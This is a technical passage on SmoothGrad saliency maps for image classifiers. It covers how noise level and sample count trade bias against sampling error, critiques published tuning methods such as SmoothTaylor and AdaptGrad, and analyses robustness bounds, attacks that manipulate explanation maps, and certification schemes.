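Suppose that changing one pixel by $t$ changes the class score by sin(t) + 0.15·sin(20t), a slow trend plus a small, rapid ripple. The derivative is cos(t) + 3·cos(20t), which equals 4 at t = 0. The ripple is small but steep, so it contributes three quarters of the plain gradient there. Suppose the user wants only the slope of the slow trend, which is 1.

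With Gaussian noise damping each ripple by the usual factor $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, the average derivative is

$$m(\sigma) = e^{-\sigma^2/2} + 3e^{-200\sigma^2}$$

and the bias is $m(\sigma) - 1$. For the variance, square the derivative and rewrite each product of cosines as a sum of cosines. The average square is then

$$\mathbb E[g^2] = 5 + \tfrac12 e^{-2\sigma^2} + 3e^{-361\sigma^2/2} + 3e^{-441\sigma^2/2} + \tfrac92 e^{-800\sigma^2}$$

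and subtracting $m(\sigma)^2$ gives $s(\sigma)^2$. In the table, the total error is the square root of the expected squared error. The last column gives the number of samples at which the sampling error has fallen to the size of the bias.

| σ | Bias | Standard deviation of one sample | Total error, n = 50 | Total error, n = 200 | Samples until bias dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +2.94 | 0.08 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1 |
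| 0.1 | +0.40 | 2.09 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 27 |
| 0.2 | −0.02 | 2.12 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 12,700 |
| 1 | −0.39 | 2.17 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 30 |

At σ = 0.01, every sample gives nearly the same wrong estimate, so one is as good as 200. At σ = 0.1, about 14% of the ripple survives the averaging, and even infinitely many samples would leave an error of 0.40. At σ = 1, the noise removes the ripple but also flattens the slow trend. Extra samples justify the added computation only at σ = 0.2, where quadrupling their number halves the error. With 50 samples, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 takes no extra computation and helps more than any number of extra samples at σ = 0.1.

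The standard deviation is almost the same in the last three rows, so it can't be used to identify σ = 0.2 as the best choice. The standard error computed from the samples measures how precise the map is but not whether it describes the right thing.

The choice of σ also has to be more exact when n is large. With 50 samples, any σ between 0.16 and 0.3 gives an error of about 0.30, because sampling error hides the differences in bias. With 5,000 samples, the error is 0.035 at σ = 0.2 and 0.053 at σ = 0.3.

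The best noise level depends on which quantity the user wants to estimate. If it is the plain derivative, 4, the bias is only −0.06 at σ = 0.01 but −3.02 at σ = 0.2. The example is also unusually easy because the unwanted ripple is 20 times faster than the trend. If the ripple were only three times faster, no noise level would separate the two cleanly. The average would still equal 1 at a σ of about 0.75, but only by coincidence, with the trend contributing 0.76 and the leftover ripple 0.24.

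### Advice judged by eye

Most users follow the advice of Smilkov and colleagues to set σ to 10–20% of the pixel range and n to about 50. This advice rests on two sets of maps from the Inception v3 network. To choose the noise level, they mapped five gazelle photographs using 50 samples per map and found that 10–20% noise seemed to balance sharpness against the structure of the image. To choose the number of samples, they fixed the noise at 10% and saw little change beyond n = 50. They judged both by eye because they considered measuring map quality an unsolved problem, and they noted that the ideal noise level varied between images.

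They never varied the two settings together, so their finding about n applies to 10% noise. For the worked pixel, going from 50 to 200 samples lowers the total error by 14% at σ = 0.1 but by 50% at σ = 0.2. Someone who tried extra samples only at σ = 0.1 would wrongly conclude that they are hardly worth computing at any noise level.

The advice has nevertheless become a default. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* also uses about 50 samples, and *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) uses SmoothGrad with 50 samples and 15% noise as a baseline for its own method.

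*SAM* compared maps at a noise level of σ = 0.2 with maps at 0.1 and 0.3, keeping the other settings at their defaults. The maps of ordinary networks changed much more than those of adversarially trained ones. For GoogLeNet, the average rank correlation between maps was 2.5 times higher after adversarial training. In the paper's example, raising σ made an ordinary ResNet-50's map noisier and the adversarially trained version's map smoother.

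Raising the noise level σ can make a map look noisier if n stays fixed. In the worked pixel, raising σ from 0.2 to 1 lowers the average derivative from 0.98 to 0.61, while the standard error at 50 samples stays near 0.30, so the average falls from 3.3 to 2.0 times the standard error. Rescaling the map for display then makes the sampling error more visible. *SAM* changed one setting at a time, so its comparison does not show how much of the difference between noise levels came from sampling error.

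*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* kept sampling until the estimates changed by no more than 0.005, which took 256 samples per image on average. This rule adapts $n$ to the image, but the last change is a poor measure of the remaining error. One new sample changes the average by about $s/n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the samples, while the standard error of the average is about $s/\sqrt n$. If the 256th sample changes the average by 0.005, the standard error is about 16 times as large, or 0.08. A stopping rule based on the standard error avoids this problem.

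### SmoothTaylor and a joint grid

The fullest test of both settings together used a related method, SmoothTaylor. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, start from a first-order approximation of the score at the image $x$, computed from a nearby point $z$:

$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(z) + \sum_i (x_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c(z)}{\partial x_i}$$

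Each term in the sum is one pixel's share of the score difference between $z$ and $x$. Since no single $z$ is the obvious choice, SmoothTaylor averages the terms over R noisy copies of the image, $z^{(r)} = x + \varepsilon^{(r)}$:

$$\mathrm{SmoothTaylor}_i(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(x_i - z_i^{(r)}\big)\,\frac{\partial S_c(z^{(r)})}{\partial x_i}$$

Like Integrated Gradients, it multiplies gradients by a difference from a reference point, but its reference points surround the image instead of lying on a line from a fixed baseline. R corresponds to n.

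Goh and colleagues describe the method as SmoothGrad applied to the product of gradient and noise. This product makes a large difference to what the map means. Because $x_i - z_i = -\varepsilon_i$, Stein's lemma gives the infinite-sample map as

$$-\mathbb E\left[\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right] = -\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 \bar S_c(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

where $\bar S_c$ is the smoothed model. SmoothTaylor therefore estimates the smoothed model's curvature, whereas SmoothGrad estimates its slope. For a linear classifier, the infinite-sample SmoothTaylor map is zero for every pixel.

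A map with finite R is not zero even then. Each entry is a weight times the average of R noise values, and this average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt R$. A single entry is not very informative, but the average absolute value over a patch of many pixels still shows where the weights are large. The map can therefore do well in a test that ranks patches even if it consists entirely of sampling error. This matters when applying the results to SmoothGrad.

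The experiment used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and two networks, DenseNet121 and ResNet152. The main grid combined σ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with R = 100, 150 and 200. After the usual ImageNet rescaling, pixel values run from about −2.12 to 2.64, so these noise levels are about 6%, 10.5% and 15% of the range.

Goh and colleagues scored the maps in two ways, and lower is better for both:

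- **Perturbation score.** They divided each image into windows of 15 by 15 pixels, ranked the windows by average absolute attribution and replaced the top 30 with random noise, one after another. At each step they tried 50 random replacements and kept the one with the median effect. The score is the area under the curve of the network's output.
- **Roughness score.** They measured the average absolute difference between neighbouring pixels of the map, then repeated this on smaller and blurrier copies and took the area under the resulting curve.

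The table shows the results for all tested noise levels at R = 100.

| σ | Percentage of range | DenseNet121 perturbation | DenseNet121 roughness | ResNet152 perturbation | ResNet152 roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.002% | 23.45 | 1.79 | 23.00 | 1.55 |
| 0.001 | 0.02% | 23.60 | 1.53 | 23.14 | 1.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 23.90 | 1.57 | 23.46 | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 22.03 | 1.43 | 21.44 | 1.22 |
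| 0.3 | 6% | 21.24 | 1.28 | 20.83 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 21.25 | 1.23 | 21.00 | 1.14 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 21.39 | 1.20 | 21.37 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 21% | 21.88 | 1.17 | 22.16 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 42% | 23.54 | 1.19 | 24.48 | 1.27 |

The perturbation score is best at 6–10% noise and gets worse below and above that range. Goh and colleagues attribute the poor results at very low noise to noisy copies that stay in the same linear region as the image. The roughness score is best at about 21% noise. They write that roughness seems to increase with σ, but in their table it decreases throughout the main grid, on both networks and at every R, and rises again only at σ = 2.

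The best noise level therefore depends on which of the two scores is used. On ResNet152, raising the noise level from 6% to 15% makes the map smoother but worse at finding the windows that affect the output.

On ResNet152, extra samples help more when the noise is stronger. Doubling R from 100 to 200 improves the perturbation score by 0.05 at σ = 0.3, by 0.14 at 0.5 and by 0.23 at 0.7. But the extra samples don't make up for too much noise, since 200 samples at σ = 0.7 still score worse (21.14) than 100 samples at σ = 0.3 (20.83). On DenseNet121, doubling R improves the score by about 0.1 at each noise level. The tables give no uncertainties, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

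The next table compares results for different numbers of samples at σ = 0.5 with results for Integrated Gradients. Each Integrated Gradients map uses 50 points along the line from the baseline to the input. The noise baselines are images of uniform random noise, and when several are used, the map is the average over them.

| Method | Gradients per map | DenseNet121 perturbation | DenseNet121 roughness | ResNet152 perturbation | ResNet152 roughness |
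|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothTaylor, R = 10 | 10 | 21.74 | 1.55 | 21.43 | 1.43 |
| SmoothTaylor, R = 100 | 100 | 21.25 | 1.23 | 21.00 | 1.14 |
| SmoothTaylor, R = 150 | 150 | 21.20 | 1.19 | 20.95 | 1.10 |
| SmoothTaylor, R = 200 | 200 | 21.13 | 1.16 | 20.86 | 1.07 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 50 | 23.63 | 1.52 | 22.87 | 1.51 |
| Integrated Gradients, 1 noise baseline | 50 | 21.51 | 1.62 | 21.05 | 1.54 |
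| Integrated Gradients, 5 noise baselines | 250 | 21.54 | 1.52 | 20.99 | 1.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 noise baselines | 500 | 21.46 | 1.45 | 21.02 | 1.37 |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 noise baselines | 1,000 | 21.43 | 1.39 | 21.02 | 1.32 |

SmoothTaylor maps are smoother than Integrated Gradients maps and take less computation, but most of the gap in the perturbation score comes from the black baseline used for Integrated Gradients. Replacing that baseline with a single noise image brings Integrated Gradients within about 0.3 points of SmoothTaylor at R = 100. With five noise baselines on ResNet152, Integrated Gradients does better than SmoothTaylor at σ = 0.7. The perturbation test may favour noise baselines because it replaces image windows with uniform random noise.

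### A noise level for each image

Since the distance to the nearest linear regions differs between images, Goh and colleagues also tried a separate σ for each image. Their method, adaptive noising, starts from the image's average absolute pixel value and moves σ up or down in steps that start at 0.1 and shrink when a step fails to improve the score. It takes at most 20 steps and keeps the σ with the lowest score, which is the perturbation score in one version and the roughness score in another.

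| SmoothTaylor, R = 150 | DenseNet121 perturbation | DenseNet121 roughness | ResNet152 perturbation | ResNet152 roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 for all images | 21.19 | 1.24 | 20.79 | 1.16 |
| σ = 0.7 for all images | 21.30 | 1.15 | 21.32 | 1.04 |
| σ tuned on perturbation | 19.55 | 1.14 | 19.30 | 1.05 |
| σ tuned on roughness | 22.14 | 0.99 | 22.52 | 0.85 |

The paper concludes that adaptive noising is better than constant noise. But the search chooses σ for each image using the same score that the table reports, which makes adaptive noising look better than it is. Both the map and the replacement noise are random, so the score would vary between runs even at a fixed σ. The lowest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.9 standard deviations below their mean. A standard deviation of about 0.9 points per image would therefore produce the whole improvement on DenseNet121, even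 if σ had no effect.

The score that the search did not optimise is better evidence. Maps tuned on perturbation are about as smooth as maps with a fixed σ of 0.7. Tuning σ on roughness to make the maps look smooth gives worse perturbation scores than every setting in the main grid. A fairer test of the perturbation-tuned version would choose σ with one set of random replacements and report the score on another.

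Tuning on perturbation also takes a lot of computation. Each score requires 150 gradients for the map and 1,500 network evaluations for the replacements, so a full 20-step search needs at least 3,000 gradients and 30,000 evaluations per image.

Murphy and Shrestha use a rule that takes less compute and does not depend on the evaluation metric. Their method, Reveal-IG, follows a path of noise distributions from pure Gaussian noise to the image with a little noise left, and averages gradients over the noise at each step. For each image, the rule finds the largest final noise level σ at which the average class score of ten noisy copies is at least 95% of the clean image's score. The rule uses no gradients, so it would also work for SmoothGrad.

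They compared this rule on ResNet-50 with six fixed noise levels, from 1/256 to 1 in rescaled pixel units. Of these, σ = 0.25, about 5% of the pixel range, did best overall. One test ranks pixels by positive attribution and subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. On this test, σ = 0.25 scored 0.234 and the per-image rule 0.219, with uncertainties of about 0.009. With the rule, a slightly larger share of positive attribution fell on the labelled object, 0.609 against 0.596, but the uncertainty was about 0.015. A per-image σ therefore showed no clear advantage over a good fixed one. The comparison favours the fixed value somewhat, because it was chosen using the same 1,000 images as the main results.

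### A noise level for each pixel

AdaptGrad gives every pixel its own noise level. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, and a revised version, *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025), appeared at NeurIPS. The method is motivated by the observation that a SmoothGrad map can still be speckled after additional samples stop changing it visibly. In the papers' example with 20% noise, the visible changes stopped at around 50 to 70 samples.

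They blame noise that pushes pixels outside the range of possible values, such as making a black pixel darker than black. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20% noise, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values were out of range, and every photograph had some. The share grows with σ. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, it is about 0.8 times σ, or 16% at σ = 20% and 8% at σ = 10%.

AdaptGrad sets the noise level of each pixel in proportion to its distance from the nearer end of the range:

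$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min(x_i - x_{\min},\; x_{\max} - x_i)}{k}, \qquad k = \sqrt2\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+c}{2}\right)$$

The user chooses the confidence level $c$, which is meant to be the share of noisy values that stay in range. The recommended $c = 0.95$ gives $k = 2.24$, which is stricter than a 95% level requires, because a normal variable stays within 2.24 standard deviations of its mean 97.5% of the time. With this $k$, the standard deviation of the noise is 22% of the range for a mid-grey pixel, 4.5% for a pixel one tenth of the way from black to white, and zero for a fully black or white pixel.

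The main measured result is sparseness, which is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the attribution:

| Network | Gradient map | SmoothGrad, 20% noise | AdaptGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.542 | 0.533 | 0.561 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.562 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.563 | 0.554 | 0.566 |

AdaptGrad produces the sparsest maps on all three networks, but its lead over the plain gradient map is small, especially on ResNet-50. When combined with Integrated Gradients, it usually scores higher than SmoothGrad does. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such measures assess explanations only indirectly. Sparseness does not show whether the highlighted pixels affect the output, and none of their four measures tests this by changing the highest-ranked pixels.

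The comparison also changes both how the noise varies across pixels and its average level. If pixel values are spread evenly, AdaptGrad's average noise level is about 11%, roughly half of SmoothGrad's 20%, so its sparser maps could come from the weaker noise alone. SmoothGrad with a uniform σ of about 11–13% would be the right control.

A more basic objection is that very dark and very bright pixels get almost no noise, so little smoothing happens in their direction. If the pixel in the worked example were black, its average derivative would stay at 4, including the ripple's contribution. In a photograph, noise on other pixels would still remove ripples that also depend on those pixels, but not ripples that depend only on the black pixel. Zhou and colleagues concede that measuring only the distance to the nearer limit may leave more of the original gradient noise.

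The problem should be worst for images that are mostly black, such as handwritten digits, and the paper's results fit this. On two checks with a small network trained on digits, the plain gradient scored 0.0209 and 0.3483. AdaptGrad's scores were very close to these, at 0.0203 and 0.3480, while SmoothGrad's were further away, at 0.0189 and 0.3625. The paper presents the scores as evidence that AdaptGrad passes the checks, but we would also expect them from a method that barely changes the gradient on such images.

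In photographs, the amount of smoothing in AdaptGrad varies with brightness, so an edge between a grey object and a white background is also an edge between strong and weak smoothing. Some of the fine detail in AdaptGrad maps could come from this variation instead of the classifier. The maps of different images are also no longer gradients of a single smoothed model. For the score $x_1^2x_2$, AdaptGrad's two infinite-sample attributions are $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2 + \sigma_1^2$, and their cross-derivatives differ because $\sigma_1$ changes with $x_1$.

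It is also unclear whether leaving the pixel range is what matters, since the classifier can compute an output for any values, and a photograph with 20% noise is unlike its training images even if every value is in range. Clipping the noisy values would be a simpler way to keep them in range, but it would brighten a black pixel by 0.4σ on average, so the average of the noisy copies would no longer match the original image.

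### A tuning procedure

The bias cannot be measured directly on a real classifier, because nobody knows the target value for each pixel. What a user can measure is how much the map changes with σ and how much of that change is sampling error. The following procedure uses both:

1. **Decide what the map should describe.** For the effect of vanishingly small changes, use the plain gradient map, which needs no noise and one gradient. For the average effect over larger changes, continue.
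2. **Find the upper limit of the noise.** Raise σ until the classifier's output on noisy copies starts to degrade, using only forward passes. The 95% rule of Murphy and Shrestha works better with the gap between the class score and its closest rival than with the raw score, because adding the same constant to all class scores changes the raw score but not the classification.
3. **Run a pilot.** On a few dozen images that won't appear in the results, compute maps at several noise levels up to the limit, such as 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. At each level, make two maps from separate noise, with 25 samples each.
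4. **Separate bias from sampling error.** Correlate the two signed maps at each level, then correlate maps from neighbouring levels. Divide each correlation between levels by the square root of the product of the two correlations within levels. For example, a correlation of 0.5 between levels looks low, but if the correlations within the levels are 0.5 and 0.6, the corrected value is 0.91, and most of the disagreement was sampling error.
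5. **Choose σ.** Look for a range of noise levels over which the corrected correlation stays close to 1, and take a value inside it. In the worked pixel, such a range lies between about 0.16 and 0.3, where the average derivative changes only from 1.01 to 0.96. If there is no such range, no single σ separates slow from rapid variation, and the honest course is to show maps at several levels.
6. **Choose n for that σ.** If two maps of $n_0$ samples correlate at $r$, two maps of $n$ samples will correlate at a chosen value $q$ when

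$$n = n_0\,\frac{q(1-r)}{r(1-q)}$$

If the two maps have a correlation of 0.5 with 25 samples, raising it to 0.9 takes 225 samples. If that needs too much compute, averaging the map over patches of pixels is another way to reduce the sampling error. Lowering σ merely to make the two maps agree is not a good alternative, because at very low noise they agree perfectly but show the plain gradient.

The settings should then stay fixed for all images in the study. If a later test compares methods by deletion or roughness, that test should not be used to choose σ.

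A flat range in step 5 shows that the map is insensitive to σ, not that it is correct.

### What to state with a map

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Under the items most relevant here, a study should report the output being explained, how the map was processed before display, the noise distribution, and the number of samples, with seeds and variance estimates. It should also include at least one measure of stability and one of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of σ as a trade-off between staying close to the image and getting a stable map, so a SmoothGrad map is hard to interpret without its σ.

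A report of SmoothGrad results should state the unit of σ, because a σ of 0.15 is 15% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only about 3% after the usual ImageNet rescaling. It should also state whether the program clipped the noisy images and whether it took absolute values before or after averaging, since these choices change the map that SmoothGrad converges to as the number of samples grows.

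A complete description can be short, as in this example: "We took gradients of the raw score of the predicted class in ResNet-50. We added Gaussian noise, not clipped, with σ = 10% of the pixel range (0.476 after rescaling), and averaged the signed gradients over 225 samples with seed 1. We then took the absolute value, kept the largest of the three colour channels, and capped values at the 99th percentile. Two signed maps from separate noise correlate at 0.90. Maps at 5% and 20% noise are in the appendix."

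## How far averaging makes a map robust

"Robust" has at least three meanings in papers that apply it to SmoothGrad maps. It can mean that a map changes little when random noise slightly alters the image, when an adversary chooses the slight alteration, or when the model is retrained (retraining stability).

Evidence for one robustness claim does not establish the others. The gradient map of a linear classifier consists of its weights, so changing the image does not alter the map, but retraining on new data does. Conversely, a training procedure that always produced f(x) = |x| would give the same map after every retraining, although the gradient jumps from −1 to 1 as x crosses 0.

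Random and adversarial changes differ mainly because images have so many dimensions. Suppose that an image lies 0.1 from a border between linear regions. Random noise of length 1 is spread over 150,528 dimensions, so its component towards the border is typically only 0.0026, and the noise practically never pushes the image across. An adversary can push it across with a change of length 0.1. A certificate that covers every change up to some length also covers random changes of that length. But even faint noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a length of 3.9, far more than certificates for photographs cover.

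### A limit on how fast the map can change

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the infinite-sample map is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a constant times the change in the image. Their Theorem 2 gives this constant as G/(2σ) if the classifier's gradient is never longer than G.

We can test this on f(x) = |x|, where G = 1. The smoothed gradient is the probability that a noisy copy of x is positive minus the probability that it is negative, or $\mathrm{erf}\big(x/(\sigma\sqrt2)\big)$. Its slope at x = 0 is $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, about 0.80/σ, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.5/σ, so the constant is too small. The proof wrongly equates the integral of the absolute difference between two densities with their total variation distance, which is half that integral.

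The correct constant follows from differentiating the Gaussian, as in the derivation of the smoothed model's gradient. Let the image move in a direction $v$ of length 1, and measure the map's change along any direction $u$ of length 1. The rate of change is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[(v\cdot\varepsilon)\,(u\cdot\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon))\big] \le \frac{G}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E|v\cdot\varepsilon| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{G}{\sigma}$$

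The example |x| reaches this limit, so no smaller constant works for all functions. *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) proves a slightly looser limit, G/σ. All three constants are proportional to 1/σ, so doubling the noise level halves the limit.

For photographs, the limit is too loose to be of much use. Two maps of length at most G can never differ by more than 2G, so the limit adds no information once it reaches 2G, which happens when the image has moved by 2.5σ. With σ = 0.1, that is a distance of 0.25. Spread evenly over the image, it changes each value by 0.00065, about a sixth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

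For random changes, a much stronger result holds. Take the derivative for pixel i, whose standard deviation across noisy copies is $s_i$, and fit a linear regression to it with the noise values as predictors. The regression slopes $J_i$ are the rates at which the smoothed attribution of pixel i changes with each input value. The regression explains a variance of $\sigma^2\|J_i\|^2$, which cannot exceed the total variance $s_i^2$. A small random change with standard deviation τ in every input value therefore changes the attribution by a typical amount of

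$$\tau\,\|J_i\| \le \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\,s_i$$

This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. With τ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the map changes by at most about a tenth of $s_i$. The sampling error with 50 samples is 14% of $s_i$, so a new random seed can affect the map more than the change to the image does.

The same comparison applies to the robustness test of Agarwal and colleagues, who altered the inputs with noise of variance 0.01 and smoothed with noise of variance 1, so τ/σ was again 0.1. With fewer than 100 samples, the sampling error is larger than the largest change the altered inputs could typically cause. They tested only random changes, so their results provide no evidence about adversarial ones.

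### Why a finite average still jumps

The Lipschitz bound applies only to the infinite-sample map. If the program reuses the same noise for every image, a finite average over a ReLU network still changes in small jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant. For f(x) = |x| with 50 samples and σ = 0.1, moving x by 0.0001 across one of the jumps near x = 0 changes the map by 0.04, which is 50 times the change in the infinite-sample map.

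The difference between two computed maps is at most the Lipschitz limit plus their sampling errors, whether the noise is reused or fresh. An adversary who knows the noise in advance can search for an image on which the sampling error is unusually large, but fresh noise prevents this.

### Manipulated maps and curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how much an adversary can do to an unsmoothed map. They chose a target map $h^t$ and searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

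$$\|h(x')-h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the attribution map, $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second keeps the output the same. The search needs second derivatives, which are zero inside the linear regions of a ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with softplus units, which are similar but have a rounded corner, for the search, and then tested the result on the original network.

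The attack targeted six attribution methods on VGG-16, using 100 ImageNet images for each. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, and every classification stayed the same. The network's output typically moved by about 0.001, yet the maps closely matched the attack's target maps. One photograph of a dog produced the map of a cat, and another target was a picture of the sentence "this explanation was manipulated". The attack also worked on three other architectures and on CIFAR-10.

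Their explanation is geometric. All images with the same class score form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient is perpendicular to this surface. If a short move along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be strongly curved. For a network with softplus units, they prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most

$$|\lambda_{\max}|\,\ell \;\le\; \beta C\,\ell$$

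where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, $C$ depends on the weights, and β is the sharpness of the softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac1\beta\ln\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

As β grows, the softplus approaches a ReLU and the bound goes to infinity, so it gives no guarantee for a ReLU network. The path between the two images can also be much longer than the straight line between them, so even very similar images can have very different maps.

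This suggests a defence called β-smoothing, which computes the map with softplus units in place of the ReLUs, with β around 1, and needs only one backward pass. For one ReLU applied to a weighted sum of the inputs, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that β-smoothing is equivalent to averaging gradients over logistic noise, which is nearly Gaussian in shape and has a standard deviation of about 1.8/β. The equivalence fails in deeper networks, although the two kinds of map look similar. Like SmoothDiff, β-smoothing replaces each on-off switch with a fraction and does not account for how switches in different layers vary together.

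SmoothGrad recovered the original map from a manipulated image when σ was raised. The manipulation had targeted the unsmoothed map, so a second test attacked the smoothed maps directly. SmoothGrad and β-smoothing were about equally robust, and both were substantially more robust than the unsmoothed maps. This shows that one attack became less effective, but a stronger attack could still succeed.

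The curvature account also shows a weakness in the Lipschitz limit. Viewers see a rescaled map, so its direction matters more than its length, and averaging usually shortens the map. The direction of an averaged map of length $\|\bar M\|$ can turn at a rate of up to $0.8\,G/(\sigma\|\bar M\|)$, which is 16/σ when the length has fallen to a twentieth of G. Averaging therefore makes the displayed map robust only if the gradients are similar enough that their average is not too short.

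### Certificates for the top-ranked pixels

A certificate is a computed guarantee that holds for every change to the image up to a stated length. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, certify how many of a map's K highest-ranked entries stay in the top K. They adapted the idea from randomized smoothing, which adds noise to a classifier's input to certify its predicted class.

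Their method requires every noisy copy's map to have entries between 0 and 1. Let $\bar h_i$ be the infinite-sample average for entry i. Moving the image by a length of at most ρ changes $\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i)$ by at most ρ/σ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the worst case, one entry falls by this amount while another rises by it. Entry i is therefore certain to stay above entry j if

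$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \ge \bar h_j$$

With ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.2, an entry that averages 0.5 is certain to stay above every entry that averages less than 0.38.

At least i of the top K entries are certified to stay there if the entry ranked i satisfies this condition against the entry ranked 2K − i. Suppose fewer than i stayed. Then at least K − i + 1 entries from outside the top K would have to enter, and at least one of them must have started below rank 2K − i. The first i entries are all certain to stay above that one, so they would all still be in the top K, which is a contradiction.

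A real map also has sampling error. With d inputs and n samples, every average is within

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For an ImageNet photograph with 50 samples and δ = 0.05, c is 0.395. Two entries must then differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the method can certify anything. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 samples, which lowers c to 0.031 but requires 164 times as many gradients.

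Even this was not enough for ordinary SmoothGrad, which was first adapted by taking absolute values and scaling each copy so that its largest entry was 1. The certificates covered almost none of the top-ranked entries, and the best one for the squared variant covered only 0.023% of them.

They therefore introduced Sparsified SmoothGrad. In each noisy copy's map, it sets a fixed share of the largest absolute values, such as the top 10%, to 1 and the rest to 0. The average is the fraction of noisy copies in which an entry ranks near the top. A milder version keeps intermediate values but caps the largest 1%, and its certificates are almost as good. Without the cap, the certificates again guarantee almost nothing, so the improvement comes mostly from limiting the influence of a few extreme derivatives.

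The ImageNet test used ResNet-50, 64 photographs and the top 20% of entries. Sparsified SmoothGrad produced useful certificates, but only for changes of length ρ = 0.03, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing 59 of the 150,528 values by one brightness step exceeds that length.

Levine and colleagues also certify individual entries. If an entry is in the top 10% in at least half of the noisy copies, their formula bounds how far an attack can lower its rank. With very weak attacks and unlimited samples, the entry is guaranteed to stay in the top 20%. With ρ = 0.03, σ = 0.2 and 8,192 samples, it is guaranteed to stay only in the top 31%.

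These certificates apply to a map of how often each derivative is large, not to the signed average. Such a map is not, in general, the gradient of any model. In direct attacks on CIFAR-10 maps, the milder sparsified version was much more robust than ordinary SmoothGrad but only about as robust as SmoothGrad-Squared, which has practically no certificate. A map with a weak certificate may therefore still be robust, because the proof can be loose.

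Another experiment shows that a robust prediction does not imply a robust map. Levine and colleagues attacked the gradient maps of two small networks trained on handwritten digits. In the ordinary network, 57.3% of the pixels ranked in the top quarter before the attack were still there afterwards, compared with 58.5% in a network trained to resist attacks on its classification. Training a network specifically to keep its maps stable raised the figure above 80%, but without a provable guarantee.

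### Certificates for the whole map and for single pixels

Instead of rankings, Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, certify the cosine similarity between the maps before and after an attack. They average attributions, mainly from Integrated Gradients, over noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r. If the image moves by ε, the ball moves with it, and the part that the two balls share contributes equally to both averages. The map $h$ can therefore change by a length of at most

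$$a = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S}$$

where M is the greatest possible length of an unsmoothed map, $V_S$ is the volume of one ball, and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two. From this, the paper derives a minimum cosine similarity of

$$T = \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2+a^2}}$$

This last step wrongly assumes that the most damaging change is perpendicular to the map. A change that also shortens the map can turn it further. The correct minimum cosine similarity is $\sqrt{1-a^2/\|h\|^2}$ if a is smaller than ‖h‖, and otherwise there is no useful guarantee. For the function |x|, moving from x = ε/2 to x = −ε/2 reverses the sign of the smoothed gradient, so the cosine similarity is −1, but the stated formula gives a minimum of 0.447.

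A stated minimum below 0.707 guarantees nothing, because it corresponds to a change longer than the map itself. All the minimums the paper reports for handwritten digits (at most 0.64) and ImageNet (at most 0.30) are below 0.707. None of 200,000 attacks on the digit maps produced a value below the stated minimum, but attacks do not necessarily find the worst case. The calculation used 100,000 samples and, according to the paper, took about 15 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

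The paper also reports that a similarity of 0.9 on ImageNet after a change of length 0.5 requires a radius of 74.6, which it calls extremely large. In 150,528 dimensions, uniform noise in that ball has a standard deviation of only about 0.19 per value, similar to ordinary SmoothGrad noise. The radius is actually too small for this guarantee, because the balls overlap too little. It gives a $V_U/V_S$ of about 1.6, and since an average of maps cannot be longer than M, the possible change is at least 1.6 times the length of the map. Even in the best case, a correct guarantee of 0.9 needs a radius of about 350, or a noise level of 0.9 per value. The discrepancy may arise because the paper treats Integrated Gradients as bounded because of completeness, which fixes the sum of the attributions but not their length, since large positive and negative entries can cancel.

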